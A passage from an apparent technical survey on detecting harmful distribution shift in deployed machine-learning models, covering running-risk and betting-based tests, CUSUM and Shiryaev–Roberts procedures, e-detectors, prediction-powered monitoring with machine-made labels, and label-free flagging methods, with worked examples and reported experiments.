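apart from rare gap sizes for which the monitor may do better. The double logarithm comes from having to share out the false-alarm allowance. Small gaps take longer to detect, so the monitor has to be ready to raise the alarm after hundreds of cases, thousands, tens of thousands and so on. Each of these periods brings its own chance of a false alarm, and together these chances must not exceed δ. The number of periods grows with the logarithm of the time, and the extra evidence needed grows with the logarithm of the number of periods.

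This factor grows very slowly. In the main example, ln ln(1/KL) is about 1.5. If the gap were a hundred times smaller, 1/KL would be about 10,000 times larger, but the double logarithm would rise only to about 2.6. Agrawal and colleagues construct a test whose time grows at this minimum rate, but the rate does not determine the constant factor, which could matter a great deal in practice.

A monitor can combine the two kinds of efficiency by running two tests, one efficient for strict false-alarm limits and the other for small gaps. It gives each test half of δ and raises the alarm as soon as either test does. Halving δ adds only ln 2 to the evidence each test needs, which raises the lower bound in the main example by about 53 labels.

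## What if the shift comes after a long period of good performance?

The calculations in the previous section assumed that the shift was present from the first case, but a model may work well for months before anything goes wrong. A monitor of running risk then reacts slowly because it averages the bad cases with all the good ones before them.

### How good cases dilute a late shift

Suppose the risk is r₀ for the first ν cases and r₁ from then on, with r₀ below the threshold θ and r₁ above it. After t cases, the running risk is [νr₀ + (t − ν)r₁]/t. It reaches θ when

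t = ν(r₁ − r₀) / (r₁ − θ).

The wait after the shift is therefore ν(θ − r₀)/(r₁ − θ) cases, which is proportional to the length of the good period.

Take a model that gets 10% of its first 10,000 cases wrong and 25% of the rest, with a threshold of 15%. The running risk reaches the threshold at case 10,000 × 0.15/0.10 = 15,000, which is 5,000 cases after the shift. In that time the model makes about 750 more errors than it would have made at its old error rate. The wait depends on how bad the shift is:

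| Error rate after the shift | Further cases until the running risk reaches 15% |
|---|---|
| 16% | 50,000 |
| 20% | 10,000 |
| 25% | 5,000 |
| 50% | about 1,430 |
| 100% | about 590 |

Even if the model got every case wrong after the shift, its running risk would stay acceptable for almost 600 cases. A lower error rate before the shift makes the wait longer. If that rate were 5% instead of 10%, the running risk would take 10,000 cases to reach the threshold after a rise to 25%, twice as many as with a rate of 10%.

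The alarm comes later still. By the same hand formula, the supervised monitor from the earlier calculation, with its rejection threshold of 19.3%, would raise it about 22,000 cases after this shift. If the error rate had been 25% from the first case, the alarm would have come after about 1,500 cases.

### The case for monitoring the running risk

The running risk does have the advantage of responding to lasting deterioration but only slightly to brief spikes. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% over 1,000 cases, then a faulty scanner raises it to 40% for the next 100. The running risk rises only to 12.7%. If the hospital repairs the scanner the next day, retraining the model would have wasted money. The running risk is also the right quantity for an operator who is accountable for the total number of errors, for example under a contract that allows an error rate of 15% over its whole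 term.

But how much a bad period raises the running risk depends on when it comes. If the scanner fails during the first 100 cases, the running risk starts at 40% and stays above 15% until case 600. After 10,000 good cases, the running risk takes 5,000 cases at 25% to reach 15%, which is much longer than a brief spike. An average over the last 1,000 cases would be more consistent. The scanner fault would raise it from 10% to 13%, and a lasting rise to 25% would take it past 15% after about 333 cases, however long the good period had been.

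An operator could also restart the monitor every month, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Twelve monthly monitors with a limit of 5% each could have a combined false-alarm probability of nearly 50%. Restarting also discards evidence. If 1,000 labelled cases arrive each month and the monitor needs about 1,500 to detect the shift, the operator will usually reset it too early.

### Betting against the current risk

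Timans and colleagues monitor the current risk instead, using the betting game described earlier. Their null hypothesis is that, at every step, the expected loss given the past is at most θ. The false-alarm probability is still at most δ, and the cases don't have to be independent.

Switching to the current risk doesn't remove the dilution by itself. If the gambler always bets the same small stake λ, the logarithm of the wealth is roughly λ times the sum of all the differences between loss and threshold. It falls throughout the good period and has to recover after the shift. The delay is then about

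ν(θ − r₀)/(r₁ − θ) + ln(1/δ) / (λ(r₁ − θ)).

The first term is exactly the time the running risk takes to reach the threshold, and the second is the time needed to gather evidence. Timans and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that the worst-case delay grows in proportion to the time of the shift. The worst case is a model that made no errors before the shift.

The gambler can avoid these losses by not betting while the model is doing well. Timans and colleagues set the stake to

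λ = (m − θ) / (s² + (m − θ)²),

where m and s² are the average and variance of earlier losses. They cap the stake at 1/(2θ) and set it to zero whenever m is below θ, so the wealth stays where it is during a good period. As explained earlier, a test of running risk can't vary the stakes in this way.

But if m covers the whole history, it is diluted too. In the example, the stake would stay at zero until the average loss reached 15%, which takes 5,000 bad cases. Timans and colleagues therefore also try a sliding window that includes only the latest losses. With a window of 200, m typically passes 15% after about 67 bad cases. The false-alarm guarantee still holds if the window affects only the stake, because the stake may depend on earlier data in any way. Recalculating the wealth from recent cases alone would break the guarantee, because it would erase the gambler's earlier losses.

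A window can also be too short. At an error rate of 10%, the average of the last 50 losses is above 15% about 12% of the time by chance, so the gambler keeps making small losing bets. With a window of 200, this happens about 1% of the time.

### What the betting experiments found

Timans and colleagues tested the method on three streams, running each setting 50 times with a fixed risk limit of 10% and a false-alarm limit of 10%.

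- *Outlier detection.* An image classifier flagged a picture as an outlier if its prediction was too uncertain. The stream began with ordinary photographs, and the share of house-number images from another dataset rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. Both missed outliers and wrongly flagged photographs counted as errors.
- *Satellite images.* A model trained on images from 2002 to 2012 gave a set of possible land uses for each image from 2013 to 2017. The loss was missed coverage, which fell slightly in the second year and then rose sharply.
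- *A ship's turbine.* A model trained on data from a healthy compressor predicted a range for the compressor's condition as it slowly wore out. The loss was again missed coverage.

In each experiment they monitored many settings of the model at once, such as different cut-offs for flagging an outlier. The table gives the betting test's average delay, counted in steps from when the true risk passed the limit. One label arrived at each step.

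| Window | Outliers | Satellite images | Turbine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 563 | 262 | 1,416 |
| 200 (365 for satellite images) | 355 | 239 | 419 |
| 50 | 349 | 239 | 394 |
| 10 | 394 | 258 | 416 |

The betting test raised no false alarms at any of these settings. The window made the largest difference for the turbine, where it cut the delay by about 70%. The shortest window was slower than a window of 50 on all three streams, which is consistent with the argument about losing bets. The delays varied widely, and for the satellite images their standard deviation was larger than their average.

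More labels per step also shortened the delay, but increased the total number of labels needed. In the outlier experiment with a window of 50, going from one label per step to ten reduced the delay from 349 to 176 steps and raised the total from 349 labels to 1,760.

The main comparison was with a monitor that raised the alarm as soon as the average observed loss exceeded 10%. This monitor was much faster but raised more false alarms. In the outlier experiment with a window of 50, its average delay was 77 steps, but its false-alarm rate was above the 10% limit for 71% of the cut-offs.

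Timans and colleagues call this baseline the running risk. It is a raw average without a confidence bound, so it isn't the monitor that Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed. The experiments are good evidence that raw averages are unreliable and that betting on recent losses shortens the delay, but they don't show how much faster the betting test is than supervised risk monitoring. The closest comparison is with another test of current risk, which uses an empirical Bernstein process and stakes that shrink over time. Without a window, that test took 807 steps to detect the outliers, compared with 563 for the main method.

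### Starting a new test at every step

In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed a more general solution, which Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe. It starts a new copy of the same test at every step, keeps all the earlier copies running, and raises the alarm as soon as any copy does. One copy starts just when the shift happens, so its data includes no good cases from before the shift, and the alarm comes no later than that copy would raise it. Because the older copies continue, the method also keeps evidence that a monthly reset would discard.

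The limit on false alarms changes, however. Lorden proved that if each copy has a probability of at most α of ever raising a false alarm, the expected time until a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least 1/α. To see why, suppose the operator starts again after every false alarm. Each false alarm then comes from a different copy, and in the long run at most a fraction α of the copies ever raise one. So false alarms occur at most once every 1/α steps on average.

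Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that their test could be restarted in this way. The operator would need a much stricter limit for each copy than for a single monitor, because a limit of 5% would guarantee an average run length of only 20 cases. A guarantee of 10,000 cases requires a limit of 0.01%.

### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

After 10,000 cases, Lorden's method has 10,000 tests to update. Two older procedures get the same benefit from a single score.

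*CUSUM*, short for "cumulative sum", keeps track of the copy with the most evidence. In the running example, suppose the monitor tests a risk of 25% against one of 15%. Each error then adds ln(0.25/0.15) = 0.51 to the score, and each correct answer subtracts ln(0.85/0.75) = 0.125. Whenever the score would become negative, CUSUM sets it to zero:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t),

where Z_t is the amount added or subtracted at step t. Resetting to zero amounts to dropping the older copies, since a copy that starts now has more evidence than one with a negative score. A long run of correct answers therefore can't build up credit.

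For an average run length of at least 10,000 cases, the monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches ln 10,000 = 9.2. At an error rate of 25%, the score grows by an average of 0.0338 per case, so the alarm comes about 270 cases after the shift, whereas the running risk in this example takes 5,000 cases just to reach the threshold. With the rejection threshold of 19.3% in place of 15%, the delay would be about 940 cases, compared with about 22,000 for a monitor based on the running risk.

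Lorden proved that when the distributions before and after the change are known and the required average run length is large, no method with the same average run length has a much shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. CUSUM's delay is longest when its score is zero at the time of the change, so a longer good period can't increase the worst-case delay.

The *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure* adds up the evidence from all the copies instead of keeping the largest. If L_t is the likelihood ratio for the latest case, the score is

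R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) L_t.

An error multiplies 1 + R by 1.67, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.88. This form makes the guarantee easy to prove. If the error rate is exactly 15%, the multiplier L_t averages 1, so the score grows by 1 per case on average. Its expected value at the alarm therefore equals the expected number of cases until the alarm. If the alarm comes only when the score reaches 10,000, the average run length is at least 10,000.

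### When the distribution of the losses is unknown

The likelihood ratios in these procedures require known distributions. For 0-or-1 losses, this only requires choosing a harmful risk to look for, but a loss such as the Brier score can have many different distributions with the same average.

Shin and colleagues introduced *e-detectors*, which need much less information. An e-detector is a nonnegative score whose expected value, whenever a monitor stops, is at most the expected number of steps taken. The proof for Shiryaev–Roberts used only this property, so it works for every e-detector.

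A risk monitor can build an e-detector by replacing L_t with the betting factor 1 + λ(loss − θ). In the example, a stake of 0.78 gives an error the factor 1.67 and a correct answer 0.88, as before. But the betting factor is also valid for any other loss between 0 and 1, as long as the current risk is at most 15%. Saha and Ramdas explain that e-detectors can be of either the CUSUM or the Shiryaev–Roberts type. An e-detector can also combine several stakes when the size of the shift is unknown, and drop some copies to save computing time.

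Restarting changes what counts as a harmful shift. The restarted monitor in the example raises the alarm around case 10,270, when the running risk is still about 10.4%. This is a false alarm under the definition used in supervised risk monitoring, because the average risk over all cases is still acceptable. An operator therefore has to decide which risk matters before comparing the delays.

### Comparing the past with the present

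*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) uses confidence sequences to detect changes without specifying what the data looked like before or after. It starts with a simple detector that calculates one confidence sequence from the first case onwards. The detector raises the alarm when the current interval no longer overlaps with an earlier one, because the two intervals can't then both contain the same true value.

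This detector limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but it takes longer to detect a change that comes late. For early changes, the delay grows in proportion to the length of the period before the change. For later changes, it grows roughly with the square root of that length, so a period 100 times longer makes the delay about 10 times longer. The growth slows because the intervals become narrower, and a smaller movement of the average is then enough to separate them.

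Their main method adds a *backward confidence sequence*, which at each step starts from the latest case and works back through the data, so some of its intervals are based only on recent cases. The detector compares these with the forward intervals and raises the alarm when two of them don't overlap. Shortly after a late change, the backward intervals already reflect the new risk, while the forward ones still reflect the old risk. If each confidence sequence has an error probability of α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α).

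Shekhar and Ramdas include harmful distribution shift among their five applications. The basic rule would raise the alarm even if a model's error rate fell from 10% to 5%, so a monitor for harmful shifts has to check the direction of the change and allow some tolerance.

A long good period helps detectors of this kind, because they have to estimate the old risk from the data. As Shekhar and Ramdas note, no method can realistically detect a change that comes right after the first case if nobody knows what the data were like before. A monitor with a fixed threshold doesn't need to estimate the old risk.

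Saha and Ramdas compared their e-detector, which also has to learn the old distribution, with one that Shekhar and Ramdas built from repeated confidence sequences. The data were normally distributed, and the mean changed after 500 steps. When the mean rose by one standard deviation, the e-detector took about 17 steps to detect the change and the other method took about 28. When it rose by two, they took 5.2 and 6.3 steps.

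Having to learn the old risk can still delay the alarm. In another simulation, Saha and Ramdas used 0-or-1 data whose average rose from 30% to 50% after about 3,500 steps. The formula for very long run lengths gives a delay of 132 steps, but a conservative version of their detector had a median delay of 314 steps.

### The price of a lifetime guarantee

Restarted tests usually guarantee only an average run length, so a false alarm will come eventually if the risk stays right at the threshold. Saha and Ramdas also construct a detector that limits the probability of ever raising one. It divides the false-alarm allowance among the copies, so that the copy starting at step s gets the share

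π_s = c / (s (1 + ln s)²),

where c makes the shares add up to 1. Later copies get smaller shares and need more evidence. If the shift comes after ν cases, the extra evidence is ln(1/π_{ν+1}), which grows roughly with the logarithm of ν.

The same weights work for a monitor with a risk threshold. In the running example, the copy that starts after 10,000 good cases gets about 1/1,800,000 of the total allowance. With a lifetime limit of 5%, it needs 17.4 units of evidence, 14.4 of them because its share is so small. At 0.0338 units per case, this takes about 510 cases. The table shows how the delay depends on the length of the good period, assuming the threshold is known and the monitor is tuned to an error rate of 25%.

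| Good cases before the shift | Running risk reaches 15% after | Restarted test, average run length of 10,000 | Restarted test, lifetime limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 cases | 270 cases | 340 cases |
| 1,000 | 500 | 270 | 430 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 270 | 510 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 270 | 670 |

The first column of delays shows when the running risk reaches the threshold, and a monitor of running risk would raise the alarm later than that. This monitor could still be the fastest after a very short good period, because a single test needs less evidence than a restarted one. After a long good period, restarting is far better, even with a lifetime guarantee.

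Saha and Ramdas describe the extra delay as secondary when the logarithm of the change time is small compared with ln(1/α), where α is the lifetime limit. This condition holds for extremely strict limits, but not for a limit of 5% and a change at time 10,000, where ln(1/α) is about 3 and the logarithm of the change time is 9.2. In the example, the lifetime guarantee nearly doubles the delay.

Saha and Ramdas prove that some extra delay of this kind is unavoidable. They divide the monitoring period into N separate windows and require the detector to catch a change in any of them before the window ends. The probabilities that the first false alarm falls in each window add up to at most α, so in at least one window the probability is no more than α/N. To detect a change there reliably, the detector needs about ln(N/α) units of evidence instead of ln(1/α).

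A lifetime limit is easiest to justify if an alarm permanently takes the model out of service. But the weaker guarantee, an average run length of 10,000 cases, may be better in practice than it looks, because that figure is for the worst acceptable model, one whose error rate is exactly 15%. If the error rate stays at 10% and the cases are independent, the same CUSUM monitor has an average run length of more than a billion cases.

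## How much sooner can a monitor alarm with machine-made labels?

Restarting a monitor stops old successes from hiding a new problem, but the monitor still needs enough true labels to show that the recent errors aren't due to chance. True labels are often scarce because an expert has to produce them, while unlabelled cases keep arriving. Zhang and colleagues' prediction-powered risk monitoring uses a second model, the *labelling model*, to label many of these cases, and a few true labels to correct its bias. The labelling model can be a larger model of the same kind as the deployed one, or a general-purpose language model that answers the same questions.

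### Correcting machine-made labels with true ones

At each time step, the monitor receives n cases with true labels and N cases without. The labelling model labels all of them, and the monitor calculates three averages:

- A is the average loss on the n cases according to their true labels.
- B is the average loss on the same n cases according to the machine-made labels.
- C is the average loss on the N other cases according to the machine-made labels.

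The estimate of the risk at that step is

R̂ = A + η (C − B),

where η is the *reliance weight*, a number from 0 upwards that sets how much the machine-made labels count.

Suppose the deployed model gets 3 of today's 10 truly labelled cases wrong, so A is 30%. Judged by the machine-made labels, the deployed model gets 4 of those 10 cases and 45 of 150 others wrong, so B is 40% and C is 30%. The 10 cases therefore seem harder than usual, so the estimate falls to 20% with a weight of 1, or to 25% with a weight of 0.5. With a weight of 0, it stays at 30% and the method becomes supervised risk monitoring.

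This way of combining a small labelled sample with many machine predictions is called *prediction-powered inference*, and statisticians use it for many other estimates too. Zhang and colleagues track the running risk by averaging the estimates over all time steps.

### Why a bad labelling model doesn't cause false alarms

Let q be the expected loss according to the machine-made labels. If both sets of cases come from the same distribution, B and C both have the expected value q. If the weight is also fixed before the step's data arrive, then

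E[R̂] = R + η (q − q) = R,

where R is the true risk at that step. The estimate is therefore unbiased, however wrong the labelling model is. If its labels always make the deployed model look right, B and C are both zero and the estimate is simply A. If it guesses at random, C − B is pure noise, which makes the estimate less precise but not too high or too low on average.

The correction matters because machine-made labels can be badly biased. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, had a language model judge whether an AI assistant's behaviour posed a security risk in 568 conversations. The model flagged about 65.5% of them, while human experts flagged about 52.5%. If the alarm threshold were 60%, a monitor using the model's uncorrected labels would eventually raise a false alarm.

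The rest of the method closely follows supervised risk monitoring and uses the same alarm rule. Because the estimates are unbiased, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is still at most δ_S + δ_T. Machine-made labels can also tighten the upper bound on the source risk. With 1,000 labelled and 15,000 unlabelled source cases, the developers could attach 15 unlabelled cases to each labelled one, calculate 1,000 separate estimates and apply a betting bound to them.

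The false-alarm guarantee, which Zhang and colleagues call assumption-free, assumes nothing about the labelling model's accuracy, but it does require the labelled and unlabelled cases in each step to come from the same distribution. Merad and colleagues report that users break this condition more often than any other, typically by correcting new machine-made labels with true labels they collected earlier.

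For example, suppose that last month a diagnostic model's true error rate was 10%, and the estimate from machine-made labels was 12%. A new microbe then raises the true error rate to 20%, but the labelling model doesn't recognize the new cases, so the estimate stays at 12%. An operator who corrects this estimate using last month's true labels subtracts 2 points, gets 10%, and misses the harm. If the machine-made labels had instead begun to overstate the error rate by more than 2 points, the same correction could cause a false alarm.

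The labelling model may change, for example when its provider updates it. The bias still cancels as long as the same version labels both sets of cases in each step. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a monitor that uses human labels to tell whether the system or the language model judging it has changed.

Each step also needs at least one true label. Zhang and colleagues tested a version for streams in which true labels arrive only at every k-th step. It raised the alarm earlier than supervised risk monitoring, but at steps without true labels it uses a label-free bound, which does need an assumption about the quality of the machine-made information.

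### Choosing the reliance weight

The best weight depends on how closely the two kinds of loss agree. The one that gives the estimate the lowest variance is

η = Cov(true loss, machine loss) / [(1 + n/N) Var(machine loss)],

where "machine loss" means the loss according to the machine-made label. Without the factor 1 + n/N, this would be the slope of a regression of the true loss on the machine loss. The factor lowers the weight because C is itself an average over a limited number of cases.

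Suppose a deployed model has an error rate of 50%, the error rate estimated from a labelling model's labels is also 50%, and each step provides 1 true label and 15 unlabelled cases. If the losses computed from the true and machine-made labels agree in 90% of cases, their correlation is 0.8 and their covariance is 0.2. The best weight is then 0.2 / (16/15 × 0.25) = 0.75, which reduces the variance of each step's estimate from 0.25 to 0.10.

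The covariance is unknown, so the monitor estimates it from the previous 60 steps, which contain 60 true labels at this rate. It can't use the current step's data, because it might then set a high weight whenever C is above B and zero otherwise, which would make its estimates too high on average. A poor estimate from past data only makes the monitor slower to alarm. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, shorter windows were better for abrupt changes and longer ones for gradual changes, but window length made little difference overall.

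### Lower variance against a wider range

A drawback of machine-made labels is that they widen the estimate's range. With a weight η of 0.75, the estimate can be as low as −0.75 (if A and C are 0 and B is 1) or as high as 1.75 (if A and C are 1 and B is 0). The confidence sequence works only for values between 0 and 1, so the monitor has to rescale the estimate by adding η and dividing by c = 1 + 2η, which is 2.5 here. This shrinks an 8-point gap between the risk and the threshold to 3.2 points.

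Proposition A.1 of Zhang and colleagues gives the condition under which the method still comes out ahead. It uses the linear boundary from the analysis of labelled data and assumes that the shift is present from the start. Let v be the variance of each step's estimate with true labels only, and v′ the variance with machine-made labels as well. With Δ, λ and ψ as before, the approximate time to alarm is

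t ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λΔ/c − ψ(λ)v′/c²).

This is shorter than the time with true labels only if

λΔ (1 − 1/c) < ψ(λ) (v − v′/c²).

The left side is the evidence lost at each step because rescaling shrinks the gap, and the right side is how much less is deducted for noise.

The table applies the formula to the example with a true risk of 50%, a 20% false-alarm limit, a known threshold and the best λ for each entry. It uses the weight that minimizes the variance.

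| Correlation of the two losses | Steps to alarm, 8-point gap | Steps to alarm, 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 152 | 2,120 |
| 0.2 | 157 | 2,080 |
| 0.4 | 152 | 1,900 |
| 0.6 | 137 | 1,560 |
| 0.8 | 112 | 1,060 |
| 0.9 | 94 | 760 |

Machine-made labels save time on an 8-point gap only if the correlation is above about 0.4, but on a 2-point gap even a correlation of 0.2 saves a little. The time to detect a small gap depends mainly on Δ²/v, and rescaling doesn't change this ratio because it divides both Δ² and v by c². So machine-made labels help most with the small shifts that take longest to detect.

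In the conversation study by Merad and colleagues, the correlation was about 0.59, and 100 expert labels combined with 468 machine-made ones gave estimates as precise as 143 to 157 expert labels alone would have. In the row for 0.6, however, the alarm comes only 10% sooner with an 8-point gap and about 26% sooner with a 2-point gap.

Proposition A.1 can be misleading because it uses the same λ for both methods. When the gap is 8 points, the best λ for true labels only is about 0.24. At that value, adding a labelling model with a correlation of 0.8 would increase the average time to alarm from 152 steps to about 224. But after rescaling, the best λ is 0.67, which gives the 112 steps in the table. An operator who relied on the proposition at the wrong λ would reject a useful labelling model. The conjugate-mixture bound largely avoids this problem because it averages over many values of λ.

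The formula also leaves out a practical source of delay. The reliance weight changes over time, but the monitor needs a fixed scale, so it rescales for the largest weight it permits. If that is 1 and the labelling model is useless, the weight will settle near zero, but the 8-point gap will still take about 202 steps to detect instead of 152. In the image tests of Zhang and colleagues, the added delay seems to have been small. With an inaccurate labelling model, the monitor was about as fast as supervised risk monitoring when it adapted its weight, but could be slower when the weight was fixed.

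### Earlier alarms in the experiments

Zhang and colleagues gave their monitor 1 true label and 15 machine-made ones per step, usually with a false-alarm limit of 25%.

In the experiment with increasingly noisy images, adding machine-made labels made the alarm come at around step 760 instead of 800. A small neural network classified everyday objects, and a much deeper network trained on the same data supplied the extra labels. A label-free monitor raised no alarm during the experiment.

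The deployed model can even provide the machine labels itself, but not if the loss is the error rate, because its labels would always match its predictions and the machine loss would always be zero. With a squared loss on its predicted probabilities, the machine loss is high when its predictions are uncertain, which gives the monitor some information. With this loss, the alarm came at around step 760, compared with 790 using only true labels.

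In the question-answering experiment, a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions on subjects from medicine to common sense. The harder questions were ones that a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had got wrong. Supervised risk monitoring raised the alarm at around step 530. Zhang and colleagues tried five labelling models, each with a fixed weight of 1 and with a weight that adapted to past data.

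| Labelling model | Average time to alarm, fixed weight | Average time to alarm, adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 steps | 509 steps |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With the weakest labelling model, a fixed weight saved only about 2 steps, so almost all of the gain came from adapting the weight. With the strongest model, even a fixed weight saved about 70 steps.

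The earlier comparison of three starting points for the clock used the Qwen2-VL-7B result. The next table adds GPT-4.1, using rounded alarm times for the adaptive version.

| The clock starts at | True labels only | With Qwen2-VL-7B | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start of monitoring (step 0) | 530 steps | 500 (6% less) | 450 (15% less) |
| the shift (step 200) | 330 | 300 (9% less) | 250 (24% less) |
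| the crossing (step 280) | 250 | 220 (12% less) | 170 (32% less) |

The last row is the fairest measure of what the machine-made labels contributed, but the second row matters more to people who receive wrong answers. A good labelling model shortens their wait for an alarm by about a quarter, and a mediocre one by less than a tenth.

### Are the gains worth having?

The gains are modest but can be cheap. Merad and colleagues estimate that an expert review costs several dollars in fields such as healthcare and law, while a language model's judgement costs cents. If a true label costs $5 and a machine-made one costs 1 cent, labelling all 16 cases in a step by machine costs 16 cents. The same money would buy only about 3% more true labels, which could hardly bring the alarm forward by 15%. If a machine-made label costs 10 cents, the same money would buy about a third more true labels, which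 might well bring the alarm forward by more than the machine-made labels would.

A 25% chance of a false alarm is high for a monitor that can take a model out of service, but a stricter limit needn't reduce the benefit of machine-made labels. In the formula for the linear boundary, the alarm times of both methods are proportional to ln(1/δ). If the operator lowered the limit on the deployment bound from 20% to 1%, the alarm time would rise from 152 to 435 steps without machine-made labels and from 112 to 319 with them, so the labels would save 116 steps instead of 40. This is only a prediction, because the experiments used the looser limit.

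A bigger weakness is the choice of scenarios. Zhang and colleagues found earlier alarms in several other tests, including one with a small medical language model and one with a simulated radio receiver that labelled its own signals, but they created all these shifts themselves. In the main language-model test, they chose the harder questions based on which ones a Qwen model failed. Other Qwen models may well fail on the same questions, and if the labelling model gives the same wrong answer as the deployed one, the machine loss is zero. GPT-4.1's advantage may therefore come partly from making different mistakes from the deployed model, as well as from making fewer.

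GPT-4.1 is also far more capable than the 2-billion-parameter model it helped to monitor, but the developer of a leading model may have no better model to use for labelling. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, 2024) shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this kind of correction can at best halve the number of true labels needed. Even then, a monitor's time to alarm can fall by less than half. In the example with an 8-point gap, halving the variance with unlimited machine-made labels would cut the time to alarm by 19%, from 152 steps to about 123.

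### The method in software

Merad and colleagues include prediction-powered risk monitoring in GLIDE, an open-source Python library. The user supplies batches of true and machine-made labels and a threshold fixed in advance. GLIDE doesn't estimate a source risk, so a user who wants to allow a certain increase over past risk has to add the margin for uncertainty by hand.

The library's documentation and the paper describe different bounds. GLIDE's *Monitors* rescales the estimates and averages over all values of λ between 0 and 1 with equal weight, much as in the original method. The paper's bound treats each batch's estimate as approximately normal. It needs no rescaling, so it avoids the penalty for the wider range, but its false-alarm guarantee is only approximate. Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 true labels per batch for this bound, which rules out the setting of 1 true label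 per step.

GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* tests the method on 250 simulated streams per scenario. Each stream had 100 batches of 160 cases, 40 of them with true labels, and the correlation between true and machine-made labels was 0.85. The true risk was 30% and the threshold was 35%. With a false-alarm limit of 20%, the monitor hardly ever raised a false alarm, which suggests that the bound is very cautious. When the risk rose by 12.5 to 22.5 points after 25 batches, the monitor detected the shift more often and sooner than a monitor that used only true labels. However, the average times leave out streams without an alarm, so they can make a monitor that misses many shifts look faster than it is.

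An alarm can still come late with machine-made labels, as a weekly example in GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* shows. A simulated customer-service assistant initially gives false information in 28% of conversations, and the threshold is 30%. Each week a language model judges 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. After week 15, the rate starts to climb towards 63%. The current rate passes the threshold in week 18 and the running rate in week 25, but the alarm comes only in week 38, when the current rate is about 55%.

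More accurate machine-made labels could shorten the 13 weeks between when the running rate crossed the threshold and the alarm, but not the 7 weeks before the crossing, when the good early weeks kept the running rate down. GLIDE suggests making the monitor more sensitive by averaging over only recent batches. That would need a different bound, because the existing one covers only the average since monitoring began.

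## Can a monitor work without labels, or buy them only when needed?

Prediction-powered risk monitoring needs fewer true labels, but it still needs a steady supply. A lender that has to wait months to see which loans default has no labels in the meantime. Its monitor can still estimate the model's losses from the inputs alone, if the operator makes an assumption about how those estimates behave after a shift. If labels are available but expensive, the monitor can use the inputs to decide when to buy them.

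### Flagging cases that look bad

The obvious way to monitor without labels is to train a second model, the *error estimator*, to predict the deployed model's loss on each case, then run supervised risk monitoring on the predicted losses as if they were real. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues call this the plug-in approach in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024). They found that it often fails because error estimators tend to predict the size of a loss poorly. In their tests on tabular data, the estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in the true losses.

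Their own method only requires the estimator to rank most cases in roughly the right order, which can be easier than the deployed model's task. If a diagnostic model does badly on one group of patients, for example, the estimator only has to recognize that group. The method has five steps.

1. Train the error estimator on labelled source cases.
2. Use other labelled source cases to choose two cut-offs. A case is *bad* if its true loss is above the first, and the monitor *flags* a case if its predicted loss is above the second. Amoukou and colleagues try many pairs, drop those for which 20% or more of the flagged cases aren't bad, and keep the pair that flags the largest share of the bad cases.
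3. During deployment, track the share of all cases so far that the monitor has flagged.
4. Subtract the share of source cases that were flagged but not bad, along with margins for random error. The result is a lower bound on the share of bad cases in deployment.
5. Raise the alarm when this lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the share of bad source cases plus the tolerance.

Suppose that 20% of source cases are bad and the monitor flags 15% of source cases, comprising 13 percentage points of bad cases and 2 of cases that are not bad. If it later flags 30% of deployment cases, the lower bound on the share of deployment cases that are bad is 28% before applying the margins, well above the original 20%.

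Step 4 assumes that the share of deployment cases that are flagged but not bad never exceeds the share in the source data, which is 2% here. If that is true, the false-alarm probability is at most the sum of the two error allowances, as in supervised risk monitoring.

This test reacts slowly because the lower bound misses the bad cases that the estimator doesn't flag. The bound is only about 13% on unshifted data, so it has to rise by 7 points to reach the original 20%. Amoukou and colleagues therefore prefer a second version, which compares the bound with the share of source cases that are both flagged and bad, which is 13%. This version is more sensitive, but its guarantee covers only the bad cases that the estimator can recognize. If 20% of cases are still bad after a shift but the estimator flags more of them, it can raise an alarm even though the model is no worse.

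### What the error estimator caught

Amoukou and colleagues simulated over 7,000 shifts on four datasets about house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. They removed most of one group from the training data, such as 80% of the cases above the median of some feature, and brought it back during deployment. Their flagging method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The plug-in approach detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The comparison isn't quite even, because each method had its own set of harmful shifts, namely those for which it would have raised an alarm if given the true losses.

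Their test on census data used real differences between places and years. They trained one income classifier per state on 2014 data, then applied each to the other states and to later years, with the shift starting at step 3,300.

| Method | Harmful shifts detected | Share of alarms that were false | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging | 48% | 1.9% | step 3,727 |
| Plug-in | 1% | 19% | step 4,945 |

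The flagging method took about 430 steps on average to raise an alarm after the shift, but this average must leave out the harmful shifts it missed, which were more than half. Some of the missed shifts were probably tiny, because with zero tolerance, any increase in error counted as harmful.

Detectron, another label-free method, catches far more harmful shifts than the flagging method. It trains a new classifier to agree with the deployed one on the training data and disagree with it on the deployment data. If the new classifier can disagree often, the deployed model's answers may no longer be reliable. When Amoukou and colleagues gave both methods 2,000 or more deployment cases from the health dataset, Detectron detected 96% to 98% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. The flagging method detected 40% to 74%, with 2% to 4% false alarms. Detectron's false alarm rate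 would be unacceptable for a monitor that withdraws a model, but perhaps not for one that only asks a person to check some cases.

These datasets had labels, so Amoukou and colleagues could check their assumption, which held for only about half of the shifts. In the other half, the share of cases wrongly flagged was usually less than 1 percentage point too high, which a tolerance of a few points would cover.

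### Using the model's own uncertainty

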